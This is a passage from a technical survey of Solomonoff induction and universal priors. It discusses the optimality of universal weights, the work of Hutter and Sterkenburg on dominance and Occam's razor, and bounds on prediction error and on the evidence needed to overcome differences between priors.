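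The middle row follows from the earlier bounds on the complexity of n-bit strings, since i has about log₂ i bits. Most hypotheses therefore have a universal weight not far below 1/i, and only exceptional ones, such as number 2^1000, have a weight much greater than that.

A voting scheme in Hutter (2011), *Universal Learning Theory*, shows what these bits mean in practice. Suppose that each hypothesis predicts a definite sequence of bits and that hypothesis m is true. A learner that always predicts with the first hypothesis on the list that fits the data so far can make m − 1 errors. If all the hypotheses that still fit the data vote instead, each with its own weight, every error eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total starts at 1 or less and can't fall below w(m), so there are at most −log₂ w(m) errors. If hypothesis 1,000 is true, the first method might make 999 errors,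 while voting with the weights 1/(i(i+1)) leads to at most 19. (Hutter's own example uses the similar weights 1/(i+1)².) Computable weights are enough for that improvement, but universal weights matter when the truth is something like hypothesis 2^1000. If the shortest program for that hypothesis has 100 bits, the limit is 100 errors under the universal weighting and 2,000 under the computable one.

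### Can any other reasonable prior do better?

Hutter's error bounds depend on the prior only through the weight of the true hypothesis, and they improve as that weight rises. Since the weights can't sum to more than 1, raising some means lowering others. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) asks whether any other choice could give better bounds than the universal weights 2^(−K(i)). He answers "essentially no", because the universal weights dominate every computable weighting. If a weighting w has a short program, then −log₂ w(i) is at least K(i) minus a small constant, so w can't improve the bound much for any hypothesis. Under any prior, the bounds are loose for most hypotheses, because among any 2^n of them, fewer than half can have a weight above 2^(1−n) without the total exceeding 1.

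This argument covers only what Hutter calls reasonable priors, which are lower semicomputable by a program whose length is a constant of reasonable size. He suggests that 100 is reasonable, and maybe even 2^30, but not 2^500. If 2^30 is allowed, a reasonable prior could still beat the universal weights by about a billion bits.

The definition excludes some computable priors that are easy to construct. Let r be a number whose binary digits record a thousand tosses of a fair coin, and let a prior give hypothesis r a weight of 1/2 and spread the other half over the list in proportion to 1/(i(i+1)). If hypothesis r is true, the penalty is one bit under this prior and almost certainly about a thousand bits under the universal weights. This is consistent with dominance, because any program for the prior must contain r and so is about a thousand bits long. But a person with good evidence for hypothesis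 r would hold a prior much like this one. Hutter's answer is to give U such background knowledge as an extra input and measure complexity relative to it, so that r has low complexity. Whether a prior has a short program also depends on U, since a designer can build r into the machine.

Hutter had already proved a version of the result in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, where he concedes that it is "more of a bootstrap argument". He considers only weightings with short programs, so he uses a preference for simple priors to derive a preference for simple hypotheses. He maintains that he derived the particular form 2^(−K(i)) rather than assuming it.

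Sterkenburg raises a more damaging objection for the case where the hypotheses are the semimeasures on Levin's list. The universal mixture with weights 2^(−K(i)) is itself on that list, at some position k. A mixture with weights 1/(i(i+1)) therefore contains the i-th semimeasure twice, once directly and once inside the k-th. Its combined weight is at least 2^(−K(i))/(k(k+1)). If k were 1,000, the combined weight of hypothesis 2^1000 would correspond to at most 20 bits more than the length of the shortest program for its index, whereas its direct weight alone corresponds to about 2,000 bits. The same regrouping works for any mixture that gives every semimeasure on the list a positive weight, so every universal mixture has universal weights under some description. Sterkenburg concludes that the optimality of these weights is "meaningless".

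Hutter had noticed the same effect but drew a milder conclusion, that the choice of weights is not unique and that the constants may be unacceptably large. Sterkenburg seems right that the theorem can't single out one universal mixture as the best. If a list contains no mixtures of its own members, as with the definite sequences in the voting example, regrouping is impossible, so the difference between 2,000 errors and 100 is real.

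### Does dominance justify Occam's razor?

In 1964, Solomonoff gave Occam's razor as a reason to think his model might be valid, and he took the simplest hypothesis to be the one with the shortest description. Hutter goes further in *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011). He describes science as the application of Occam's razor and says that simple explanations are more likely to predict correctly. If the universal weights are optimal and favour hypotheses with short programs, their optimality may seem to justify favouring those hypotheses.

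Occam's razor does not single out the universal weights 2^(−K(i)). As *Algorithmic Information Theory* acknowledges, it would allow any decreasing function of K. The weights 2^(−2K(i)), for example, favour simple hypotheses even more strongly, but they do not dominate every computable weighting, as the optimality argument requires. By the Kraft inequality, K(i) is at least log₂ i for infinitely many i, and for those hypotheses the weights 2^(−2K(i)) are at most 1/i². A computable weighting proportional to 1/i^1.5 exceeds them there by factors that grow without limit.

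Any prior on an infinite list of hypotheses favours simplicity in a weak sense. Fewer than a hundred hypotheses can have a weight above 1/100, and fewer than a million can have one above a millionth. If there are only finitely many hypotheses at each level of complexity, the weights must therefore approach zero as complexity increases. But this constrains only the tail of the list, not the order of the weights within any finite set. Suppose we reverse the universal weights of the first million hypotheses, so that the most complex gets the largest weight and the simplest gets the smallest. The sum stays the same, and because only a million weights have changed, the new weighting still dominates every computable one, though with a smaller constant. Scientists only ever compare finitely many theories, so a dominant prior can still favour the most complex theories they consider.

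Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) examines the argument as it applies to prediction. The first premise is that Solomonoff's predictors favour continuations that make the data more compressible. The second is that these predictors are reliable, meaning that their predictions converge with probability 1 to the true probabilities whenever the source of the data is lower semicomputable, which Sterkenburg calls "effective". The conclusion is that predictors with a preference for simplicity are reliable.

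The proof of reliability shows that the total expected error is at most −log₂ W(S), where W(S) is the weight the predictor gives the true source S. Sterkenburg points out that the same proof gives this bound for every Bayesian predictor, whatever its hypotheses and weights, provided the true source is among the hypotheses. Wood and colleagues proved that Solomonoff's predictors are equivalent to Bayesian mixtures over effective sources. So the argument establishes only that predictors that assume an effective source are reliable if the source is effective. A mixture with the reversed weights is reliable in the same sense.

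In his 2026 survey, Sterkenburg attributes the provable reliability of these predictors to dominance and finds it unclear what Occam's razor adds. He also uses the correspondence between codes and priors to argue against the simplicity reading. Every prior favours the hypotheses with short code words in its own code. Among the first million hypotheses, the code for the reversed weights gives the shortest words to those with the longest programs on U. So saying that a predictor favours simplicity is uninformative until someone has chosen a code on independent grounds.

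The same issue arises with an empirical result about neural networks. Mingard and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), set a network's parameters at random and found that it was much more likely to compute functions whose descriptions compress well under the standard Lempel–Ziv algorithm. They see a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction, though they note that a computable network can't reproduce a universal distribution. Sterkenburg finds this interesting because it identifies a particular bias, towards what this kind of compressor shortens. He thinks researchers still have to ask for which data that bias is appropriate, and that they can't get the answer from Solomonoff's theory.

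The universal weights lead to fast learning when the true hypothesis has a short program, and a defender of the simplicity reading can cite this as an advantage beyond reliability. But any prior leads to fast learning when it favours the true hypothesis. The universal weights have this advantage only if true hypotheses tend to have short programs on U, and the dominance theorem does not establish this. It shows that using the universal weights instead of another weighting w loses at most K(w) + c bits. This limit is the same whether w favours simple hypotheses or complex ones, provided the program for w is equally long in both cases.

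## What exactly is unique about universal priors?

Let P and Q be lower semicomputable semimeasures, and suppose that each of them dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure. Then P dominates Q, because Q is one of the semimeasures that P has to dominate, and Q dominates P for the same reason. So there are positive constants a and b such that

aQ(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ bQ(x) for every x.

Universal priors are unique only as a class, any two members of which agree up to a constant factor. A lower semicomputable semimeasure belongs to the class if it dominates M_U for at least one universal machine U. For example, half of M_U and the average of M_U and the uniform prior both belong.

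For some purposes, any member of the class will do. Andreev and Kumok (2014) compare two measures of a string's complexity, using some dominant semimeasure that they call "the" continuous a priori probability. They prove that a certain sum involving it can be infinite, and a constant factor can't make an infinite sum finite. Predictions depend more on which member is chosen. The probability of a 1 after x is P(x1)/P(x), and the inequality above only guarantees that this is within a factor of b/a of Q(x1)/Q(x). With interpreter constants of 12 and 20 bits, that factor is 2^32, which hardly constrains a number between 0 and 1.

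### Three definitions

Wood and colleagues compare three definitions of a universal prior that are common in the literature.

| Name | Definition |
|---|---|
| Machine prior | M_U, for a machine U that has an interpreter prefix for every machine |
| Universal mixture | A sum of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, with positive weights that an algorithm can approximate from below |
| Dominant semimeasure | Any lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others |

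Researchers already knew that machine priors and universal mixtures dominate each other. Wood and colleagues proved that the two classes contain the same functions, except for their values on the empty string. A machine prior M_U always gives the empty string probability 1, whereas a mixture gives it less because some of the semimeasures being mixed do. Wood and colleagues also proved that some dominant semimeasures belong to neither class.

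### Machine priors are mixtures, and mixtures are machine priors

To show that a machine prior is a mixture, we split each program into an interpreter and a remainder. Suppose that U prints nothing unless its input begins with the prefix I(k) of some machine on its list. Every minimal program for x then has the form I(k)p, where p is a minimal program for x on the k-th machine. Its weight is 2^(−ℓ(I(k))) × 2^(−ℓ(p)). If we group the programs by interpreter, the first factor comes out of each group's sum, and the second factors add up to M_k(x), the k-th machine's own probability for x. This proves the formula quoted earlier,

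M_U(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(I(k))) M_k(x).

By Levin's theorem, the functions M_k include every lower semicomputable semimeasure. The weights 2^(−ℓ(I(k))) are positive and, by the Kraft inequality, sum to at most 1. So M_U is a universal mixture, and the weight of each hypothesis depends on the length of its interpreter. Young showed that U may also print something on inputs that begin with no listed prefix. This allows more machines, but the set of priors stays the same.

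For the converse, we start with a mixture and build a machine for it. An algorithm can break each weight wᵢ into powers of two as its approximation to the weight rises. A weight of 5/16, for example, becomes 1/4 + 1/16. The Kraft–Chaitin construction gives each piece a self-delimiting code word. Here the code words have two and four bits. The new machine reads a code word, looks up which semimeasure νᵢ it belongs to, and runs a machine for νᵢ on the rest of the input. If the input bits are coin flips, they start with a code word for νᵢ with probability wᵢ, so the new machine's prior is the mixture.

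The new machine also needs an interpreter prefix for every machine, and Sterkenburg found a gap in the original proof of this. Many machines produce the same semimeasure, so if the construction picks one machine for each semimeasure on the list, it may leave some machines out. Sterkenburg fixes this by taking any universal machine V, whose prior M_V is somewhere on the list, and using V itself for that entry. The new machine can then imitate V after reading a code word, and through V it can imitate every other machine.

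Sterkenburg also proved that the list of hypotheses can stay fixed. Given any standard list of the semimeasures, every machine prior is a mixture over that list with computable weights that sum to exactly 1. He gives each semimeasure a small, computable part of its old weight and bundles what remains into one further semimeasure, which is on the list too. Any weight left over goes to the semimeasure that is zero everywhere. Choosing a universal machine therefore amounts to choosing a computable prior over a fixed list of hypotheses, which is the kind of choice that Bayesians already faced. (Averaging over machines doesn't avoid it, since Young proved that a weighted average of all machine priors is again a machine prior.)

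### The share that every machine prior loses

Dominant semimeasures form a larger class because machine priors have an extra property. Whenever U has printed a string x, there is some chance that it prints nothing more, and this chance has a lower limit. Wood and colleagues prove that for each U there is a constant c > 0 such that

(M_U(x) − M_U(x0) − M_U(x1)) / M_U(x) ≥ c × 2^(−K(n)) for every x,

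where n is the length of x.

The proof uses a short routine, q, that reads a number n, runs U on the rest of the input until it has printed n bits, and then stops. If we put q and a shortest program for n in front of any input that makes U's output begin with x, U prints exactly x and stops. This adds ℓ(q) + K(n) bits to the input, so U prints x and stops with probability at least 2^(−ℓ(q)−K(n)) M_U(x). The constant c is 2^(−ℓ(q)).

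If the routine takes 50 bits and the number one million takes 30, then M_U loses at least a 2^(−80) share of the string's probability at every string of a million bits. This minimum is larger for lengths that are easier to describe, so it is much larger at length 2^1000 than at most nearby lengths. Since the numbers 2^(−K(n)) sum to at most 1, these minimum losses never use up all the probability of a sequence.

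A dominant semimeasure can avoid such a loss at the first step. Wood and colleagues take any dominant semimeasure δ and define a new function δ′ that gives probability 1 to the empty string, 1/2 to each of the strings 0 and 1, and δ(x)/2 to every longer string x. This function is still a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and it is dominant because it never falls below half of δ. Since δ′(0) + δ′(1) = 1, it loses no probability at the first step. Every machine prior loses some there, so δ′ isn't a machine prior.

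The same trick works for longer strings. Sterkenburg notes that a dominant semimeasure can match the uniform prior on all strings up to any chosen length. For example, we can give each string of up to ten bits its uniform probability and each longer string x the probability δ(x)/1,024. This weakens the dominance constant by a factor of 1,024.

Wood and colleagues point out that the standard proof that universal predictors converge needs only dominance. They leave open whether the extra property of machine priors helps prediction. There is no known reason yet to prefer M_U to δ′ for prediction, so the third definition seems right for stating what is unique.

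### Machines that imitate and machines that only dominate

By Levin's theorem, every lower semicomputable semimeasure, including δ′, is the prior of some machine. Young calls a machine *optimal* if its prior dominates the prior of every machine, and *universal by adjunction* if it has an interpreter prefix for every machine. By the interpreter argument, any machine that is universal by adjunction is optimal. The machine for δ′ is optimal but not universal by adjunction, because it always prints a first bit and so can't imitate a machine that prints nothing.

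But a missing interpreter doesn't always change the prior. Sterkenburg proved that for every universal machine U, there is a non-universal machine with the same prior. His construction replaces short programs with many long ones. For example, 128 ten-bit programs together have the same weight, 1/8, as one three-bit program. The new machine gives every string the same total probability as U does, but there is no limit to how much longer its shortest program for a string can be than U's. A fixed interpreter prefix for U would limit that excess, so the machine has no such prefix. Knowing a prior therefore isn't enough to tell whether the machine behind it can imitate every other machine by adding a prefix.

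### Does the coin have to be fair?

The definition of M_U assumes that the machine's input bits are fair coin flips. If each input bit is instead 1 with probability 0.9, then on the toy machine T the one-bit program 0 has probability 0.1 and the three-bit program 111 has probability 0.729, so a longer program can be more probable than a shorter one. After T outputs a first 0, the probability that it outputs a 1 next is 0.1/0.829, or about 0.12, down from 0.8 with a fair coin.

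The coin affects the prior we get from a given machine, but Sterkenburg proved that it doesn't change the class of priors we get from all universal machines together. His theorem covers every computable measure that is *continuous*, which means that it gives probability zero to each single infinite sequence. Drawing the universal machines' input from such a measure yields exactly the machine priors. As a minor condition, the measure must give positive probability to all of a machine's interpreter prefixes, since otherwise some machines would never run.

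A biased coin can replace a fair one because a machine can read the biased flips in pairs, treat 10 as a 1 and 01 as a 0, and skip 00 and 11. The two mixed pairs are equally probable, so the resulting bits are fair. Continuity rules out sources with too little randomness for this kind of conversion. If the input were always 1111…, for example, a machine could print only one sequence.

A machine that converts its whole input in this way is not universal by adjunction, because it can't pass a program on unaltered. Sterkenburg's proof therefore splits the input as before. If the bits come from a measure μ, the k-th interpreter occurs with probability μ(I(k)), which becomes the weight of the k-th term in a mixture. The k-th machine receives the remaining bits, whose distribution may depend on the prefix.

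He still has to show that every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν appears in this mixture. For each k, an algorithm can construct a machine that turns the bits following I(k) into ν. But that machine is number g(k) on the list, and the bits following its own prefix may have a different distribution. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that for some k the machines numbered k and g(k) behave identically, so the mixture contains ν at position k.

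Solomonoff defended his model partly by appealing to indifference, arguing that we have no reason to prefer one input sequence to another of the same length. Sterkenburg concludes that the fair coin is an artefact of one way of describing the class, and that this undermines both the appeal to indifference and the link with Occam's razor, so far as either depends on the coin. The theorem does seem to defeat any argument that uses the fair coin to show that the whole class has a special property. It has less force against someone who has independent reasons for choosing a particular machine, because on a fixed machine a fair coin gives different predictions from a biased one.

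### Why the single shortest program is not enough

A simpler candidate would give x the probability 2^(−Km(x)), where Km(x) is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. The corresponding formula for programs that print exactly x and halt gives a universal prior, by Levin's coding theorem. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) proves this theorem by allotting segments of memory to programs.

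For sequences that may continue, the shortest-program prior 2^(−Km(x)) is close to M_U(x) but doesn't match it up to a constant factor. *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2005) collects the known results. 2^(−Km(x)) never exceeds M_U(x), and it is smaller by at most a factor proportional to the square of Km(x). Levin conjectured that a constant factor would be enough, but Gács refuted this in 1983 by showing that the gap is unbounded. The shortest-program prior dominates every computable measure, but it can't dominate every lower semicomputable semimeasure, since M_U is one of them.

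It is not a semimeasure either. On the toy machine T, the shortest programs for 11, 110 and 111 all have three bits, so each of these strings gets 1/8. The values of the two continuations of 11 then add up to 1/4, twice the value of 11. On a universal machine, the continuations of x also add up to more than x whenever the shortest program for x is also the shortest for one of them, because the other has a positive value too.

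Hutter constructs a universal machine on which this ruins prediction. In a three-bit version, program 000 prints zeros forever. The six programs from 001 to 110 each print their first 1 at a different one of the first six places. The prefix 111 starts an ordinary universal machine, which makes the whole machine universal. Suppose the true sequence is all zeros. At each of the first six places, the shortest program that prints a 0 next and the shortest that prints a 1 next both have three bits, so the shortest-program prior rates 0 and 1 equally.

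M_U counts all the programs instead. If we ignore the small contribution from 111, six of the seven remaining programs print a 0 first, so M_U gives a probability of 1/7 to a 1 at the first place. With 64 bits in place of three, the tie lasts for 2^64 − 2 places, or about 18 billion billion. Over those places, the probabilities that M_U gives to a 1 add up to only about 44.

### Why the class needs semimeasures

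Putnam argued that a universal method of induction would have to eventually detect every computable pattern and also be computable itself. The diagonal argument given earlier shows that no method can do both, so no computable measure dominates all the computable measures.

Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, shows that allowing probabilities to sum to less than 1 is not enough to avoid the diagonal argument. The probabilities a semimeasure assigns to 0 and 1 as the next bit still sum to at most 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or less. If the semimeasure is computable, the diagonal construction works as before. Weakening computability alone is not enough either, because the upper bounds described earlier make any lower semicomputable measure computable. A dominating element is possible only with both changes.

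| | Can a measure of this kind dominate all computable measures? | Can a semimeasure? |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | No | No |
| Lower semicomputable | No | Yes, M_U |
| Limit-computable | Yes, M_U after rescaling | Yes, M_U |

A function is *limit-computable* if an algorithm can produce, for each input, a sequence of estimates that converges to the function's value, though the estimates may rise and fall along the way.

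Sterkenburg compares the move to semimeasures with a familiar one in the theory of computation. No algorithm can list all the computable functions that give an answer for every input. If f₁, f₂, f₃, … were such a list, the function that takes i to fᵢ(i) + 1 would be computable but would differ from every function on it. If we also include functions whose programs run forever on some inputs, an algorithm can list them all. The diagonal function then causes no contradiction, because fᵢ(i) may be undefined. Similarly, an algorithm can list all monotone machines but can't pick out those that keep printing.

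Dominance alone is easy to achieve, because for any countable collection of measures, a weighted sum with positive weights dominates every member. This includes the collection of all computable measures, whose weighted sum can be an ordinary measure with no missing probability. However, that sum is not computable, and so not lower semicomputable either. M_U is special because it belongs to the class it dominates. Hutter considers this its distinguishing property, though he adds that for prediction it only matters whether the mixture is computable in some sense, not whether it belongs to its own class.

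M_U's predictions are not even lower semicomputable. Each is a ratio M_U(x1)/M_U(x), and as an algorithm's estimates of both quantities rise, the ratio can go either way. Sterkenburg proves this with another diagonal argument. If an algorithm could approximate the predictions from below, it could be used to write ones until it confirmed that M_U gives the next 1 a probability above 1/2, then write a 0 instead, and repeat. Each wait ends, because after any beginning, M_U's probability for another 1 approaches 1 as a run of ones continues. The resulting sequence is computable, so by dominance M_U must give all its initial stretches a probability above some fixed positive number. But each 0 at least halves the probability, so the infinitely many zeros drive it towards 0.

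### What normalising keeps and what it loses

Solomonoff also described a way to turn M_U into an ordinary measure. At each step, we rescale the probabilities of the two possible next bits so that they sum to 1. When the toy machine T has printed 11, for example, it gives a 0 and a 1 next a probability of 1/3 each, and the remaining 1/3 is missing. Rescaling gives 1/2 each. The normalised probability of a string x is the product of the rescaled predictions along it:

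M_norm(x) = Π M_U(yb) / (M_U(y0) + M_U(y1)),

where b runs over the bits of x in order and y is the part of x before b.

Normalising M_U preserves dominance. Since M_U(y0) + M_U(y1) is at most M_U(y), rescaling never lowers a prediction, and M_norm(x) is at least M_U(x) for every x. Any lower bound on M_U relative to a hypothesis therefore holds for M_norm with the same constant.

After normalising, M_norm is no longer lower semicomputable, only limit-computable. If it were lower semicomputable, it would be computable, because it is a measure, and Putnam's argument rules out a computable measure that dominates all the others. M_norm is therefore also outside the class whose members must agree up to a constant factor. It dominates M_U, but the proof that M_U is dominant applies only to lower semicomputable semimeasures, so it provides no upper bound on M_norm.

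Sterkenburg asks why someone who accepts a limit-computable prior should not take a mixture of all limit-computable measures. Such a mixture would cover more hypotheses than M_norm. But Hutter proved that no limit-computable semimeasure dominates all limit-computable measures, so the mixture would not be limit-computable.

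## What does the constant cost in prediction errors and in evidence?

Dominance limits how far a predictor using any universal prior can fall behind any predictor it dominates. In log loss, the limit is exactly the length of an interpreter prefix, and from that we can derive limits on squared errors and wrong guesses. These limits apply to totals, so they constrain any single prediction very little.

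### The price in log loss

If a predictor gave probability p to the bit that then occurs, its *log loss* is −log₂ p bits. The loss is 0 if p was 1, one bit if p was 1/2, and about ten bits if p was 1/1,000. A string's probability is the product of the successive predictions, so the losses along x add up to −log₂ P(x). Taking logarithms of the interpreter bound M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c(U,T)) M_T(x) therefore gives

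total loss of M_U on x ≤ total loss of M_T on x + c(U,T).

This holds for every x, with no assumption about where the data come from. Sterkenburg proves more generally that, on any sequence, a Bayesian mixture loses at most −log₂ w(i) bits more than its i-th predictor. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, stress that the bound holds even if an adversary chooses the data.

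Suppose again that U can imitate the toy machine T after reading a 40-bit interpreter. On the sequence 010101…, M_T loses one bit in total, so M_U loses at most 41 bits, however long the sequence is. The uniform prior loses a million bits on the first million observations. Between two universal machines, the bound holds in both directions. If c(U,V) is 12 and c(V,U) is 20, U's total loss is never more than 12 bits above V's or more than 20 bits below it.

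Because the excess has a fixed limit, its average per observation tends to zero. An excess of twelve bits averages 0.012 bits over a thousand observations and 0.000012 over a million. Young shows that for a dataset of many separate sequences, the average excess per sequence also tends to zero as the dataset grows. But the bound is useless until there are more observations than bits in the prefix. On 1,000 observations, the uniform prior can't lose more than 1,000 bits, so a guarantee that M_U loses at most a million bits more than some rival is no better than the guarantee we already have for the uniform prior.

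The actual excess can be far below the limit. In Müller's example, U_nice needs a prefix of about a million bits to imitate U_bad, which has a one-bit program for the random string s. If we carry the example over to monotone machines, U_nice's excess loss is that large only when the data follow s. On any string that departs from s, U_bad must read an extra bit before it runs U_nice's programs, so it gives the string exactly half the probability that U_nice does, and U_nice's loss is one bit lower than U_bad's.

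Ebtekar and colleagues prove more generally that M_U's excess loss is at most the information that the rival's program contains about the data, plus a constant that depends only on U. They measure that information as the number of bits by which the loss would fall if U had access to the rival's program. A million random bits in the program therefore add nothing to the bound if they have no bearing on the data. The excess can still be large when the rival is a specialised method that uses background knowledge, so they propose giving U access to that knowledge too.

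### The price in squared error

Log loss punishes confident mistakes severely. A more familiar question is how far M_U's probabilities are from the true ones. Suppose that the data come from a computable measure μ, and let K_U(μ) be the length of the shortest prefix that makes U produce output with distribution μ when coin flips supply the rest of its input. (Some authors use the length of a program that computes μ, which changes the bounds by a constant.) At each step, let y be the true probability that the next bit is 1, and z the probability that M_U gives it after normalising. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected total of the squared errors (y − z)², over infinitely many predictions, is at most

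(ln 2 / 2) K_U(μ), or about 0.35 K_U(μ).

Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* gives the full proof, which has three steps. The first is dominance, which means that M_U(x) is at least 2^(−K_U(μ)) μ(x). Normalising can only raise M_U(x), so the logarithm of μ(x)/M_norm(x) is at most K_U(μ) bits for every x. Its average when μ generates x is therefore also at most K_U(μ) bits.

The second step splits this average into one term per prediction. Both μ(x) and M_norm(x) are products of successive predictions, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum. Given the bits so far, the expected contribution of the next one is

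d(y,z) = y log₂(y/z) + (1 − y) log₂((1 − y)/(1 − z)).

This quantity is the *relative entropy*, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, of the two predictions. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise.

The third step compares relative entropy with squared error, using the inequality

(y − z)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) d(y,z).

To prove the inequality, we hold y fixed, write the relative entropy with natural logarithms, and subtract 2(y − z)². The difference is zero at z = y, and its derivative with respect to z is (z − y)(1/(z(1 − z)) − 4). Since z(1 − z) is at most 1/4, the second factor is never negative. The difference therefore decreases until z = y and increases after that, so it is never negative. Summing the inequality over all predictions gives Solomonoff's bound.

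Milovanov (2020) notes in *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences* that the proof needs only dominance. For dominant semimeasures that are not machine priors, −log₂ of the dominance constant replaces K_U(μ).

If K_U(μ) is 100 bits, the expected sum of the squared errors is at most 34.7. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of predictions off by 0.1 or more is at most about 3,470. For errors of 0.5 or more, the limit is about 139. Since the expected sum is finite, the errors tend to zero with probability 1.

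Changing the machine changes these figures only through K_U(μ). Because prefixes can be strung together,

K_U(μ) ≤ K_V(μ) + c(U,V).

Each bit of the interpreter adds at most 0.35 to the upper bound on total squared error. A 12-bit interpreter adds about 4, and a million-bit interpreter adds about 350,000. The average squared error per prediction still tends to zero in both cases, but the longer interpreter needs 35 million predictions to guarantee that its added average error is below 0.01.

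### Sequences without randomness

When the source is a single computable sequence, the true probability of each bit is 0 or 1. Hutter notes that a finite sum of squared errors does not then guarantee a finite number of wrong guesses. Suppose a predictor gives the wrong bit a probability of 1/t at step t. The squares 1/t² have a finite sum, but the probabilities 1/t do not, so a predictor that guesses at random according to its probabilities will make infinitely many errors.

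A direct argument rules this out for M_U. If p is the probability of the bit that occurs, then 1 − p is at most −ln p. Summing these inequalities along the sequence, as in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, shows that the probabilities 1 − p total at most K_U(μ) ln 2, which is about 69 for a sequence with a 100-bit program. A predictor that always chooses the more probable bit makes at most 100 errors on such a sequence, the same limit as for the voting scheme described earlier. Each extra bit of interpreter raises this limit by at most one error.

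No other method could do much better on all such sequences. Any predictor that always chooses a definite bit gets every choice wrong on some 100-bit string, and gets half its choices wrong on average over all 100-bit strings. If we continue each of these strings with zeros, we get 2^100 computable sequences, most with programs of about 100 bits or slightly more. Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, cites a counting argument of this kind to show that a number of errors proportional to the complexity is unavoidable for most sources.

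With a random source, even a predictor that knows μ makes errors. Hutter compares the expected number of errors, E, that this informed predictor makes with the number that the universal predictor makes. Both guess at random in accordance with their probabilities. The universal predictor makes fewer than

H + √(2EH)

additional errors, where H is at most K_U(μ) ln 2. With a 100-bit source, if the informed predictor makes 10,000 errors, the universal one makes at most about 1,250 more, or 12%. By the time the informed predictor has made a million errors, the limit on the excess is about 12,000, or 1.2%. Here the number of additional errors may keep growing, but it becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of the total.

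A predictor may have few errors left to make even when K_U(μ) is large. Hutter imagines a source that repeats one image with a complexity of about a million bits. The total bound allows nearly a million errors. But once the predictor has seen the image, Hutter's limit on future errors depends on the number of extra bits needed to describe the source given the image, plus a small term for the complexity of the number of bits seen so far. Few extra bits are needed, because "repeat this" is a short description. So data can remove a large disadvantage quickly if they contain the information that the machine lacked.

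### Why the next prediction has almost no guarantee

A limit on the total loss does not determine when the loss occurs. A predictor could lose 40 bits by giving the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 forty times, 0.9 about 263 times, or 2^(−40) once. If the data follow a computable sequence, dominance guarantees only that M_U never gives the actual next bit a probability below 2^(−K_U(μ)).

The comparison between two machines is just as loose. Let x be the data so far. By the two-sided bound, moving from V to U can change the odds of a 1 against a 0 by a factor of up to

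2^(c(U,V)+c(V,U)).

The same limit applies to the odds between two hypotheses whose prior weights are 2^(−K), since complexities obey the same two-sided bound. If the two constants add up to 20 bits, the odds on the two machines can differ by a factor of up to about 1.05 million. That is enough to turn odds of 999 to 1 into odds of 1 to 999, which takes a factor of 998,001. A person using one machine could be almost certain of a hypothesis that someone using the other has almost ruled out, even though both have seen the same data and reasoned correctly.

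*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* gives a natural case, a sequence that starts with ten zeros and could either continue with zeros or switch to ones. In Python, the all-zeros pattern has the shorter program, but on what the paper calls a "gruesome" machine, the pattern with the switch does. The name comes from Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald observed so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue".

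Suppose the two patterns have programs of 20 and 30 bits on one machine, and of 30 and 20 bits on another. Ignoring all other programs, the first machine gives odds of 1,024 to 1 that the next bit is a zero, and the second gives the same odds that it is a one. *A Dilemma* emphasises that even if the two priors come to agree in the long run, this is no reason to expect green rather than grue after any particular number of emeralds.

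Even on a single machine, the risk of error can jump from one observation to the next. A program that prints n ones and then a zero needs little more than K(n) bits. Hutter proves that, after n ones, M_U gives a zero a probability of 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. This probability is much higher when n is a simple number such as 2^20 than when n is a typical number of similar size. Hutter thinks this is odd but not absurd, and mentions the software failures that people expected on 1 January 2000. The total bound keeps large jumps from happening too often.

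For computable sequences in general, the only bound of this kind that Hutter could derive is that the probability of the wrong bit is at most about 2^(2k−K(n)), where k is the length of the shortest program for the data. If k is 100, the bound is uninformative until K(n) exceeds 200 bits. This requires an n with well over a hundred binary digits, which is more observations than anyone will ever make. Hutter accepts that predictions can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than a typical interpreter.

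One response is to make no claims about short strings. *Realism about the external world* (2026), which builds a theory on these priors, counts only statements that hold for every universal machine as predictions, and these mainly concern long strings. This avoids arbitrary answers, but it gives no answer to someone who must make a decision from a short string.

### How many observations make up for a bit

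We can estimate how long a string must be by counting the observations needed to overcome a machine's preference for one hypothesis over another. Each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is the evidence in bits. If hypothesis A's program is 100 bits longer than hypothesis B's, A starts with odds of 1 to 2^100, and it takes 100 bits of evidence for A to make the odds even. Ten more bits bring the odds to about 1,000 to 1 in A's favour.

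If A is true and predicts every bit with certainty while B always says 1/2, each observation provides one bit of evidence, so 100 observations are enough. Evidence accumulates more slowly when the predictions are closer together. Suppose A says that a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and B says that it is fair. A head provides log₂(0.6/0.5), or 0.263 bits, in favour of A, and a tail provides 0.322 bits against it. If A is true, the average is

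0.6 × 0.263 − 0.4 × 0.322 ≈ 0.029 bits per toss,

and it takes about 3,400 tosses to gain 100 bits.

| True hypothesis | Rival | Average evidence per observation | To overcome 20 bits | To overcome 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts every bit with certainty | Says 1/2 | 1 bit | 20 | 100 |
| Predicts every bit with certainty | Gives the correct bit 0.9 | 0.152 bits | 132 | 658 |
| Heads with probability 0.6 | Fair coin | 0.029 bits | about 690 | about 3,400 |
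| Heads with probability 0.51 | Fair coin | 0.00029 bits | about 69,000 | about 350,000 |
| Agrees with the rival on all the data | Agrees with the true hypothesis | 0 | never | never |

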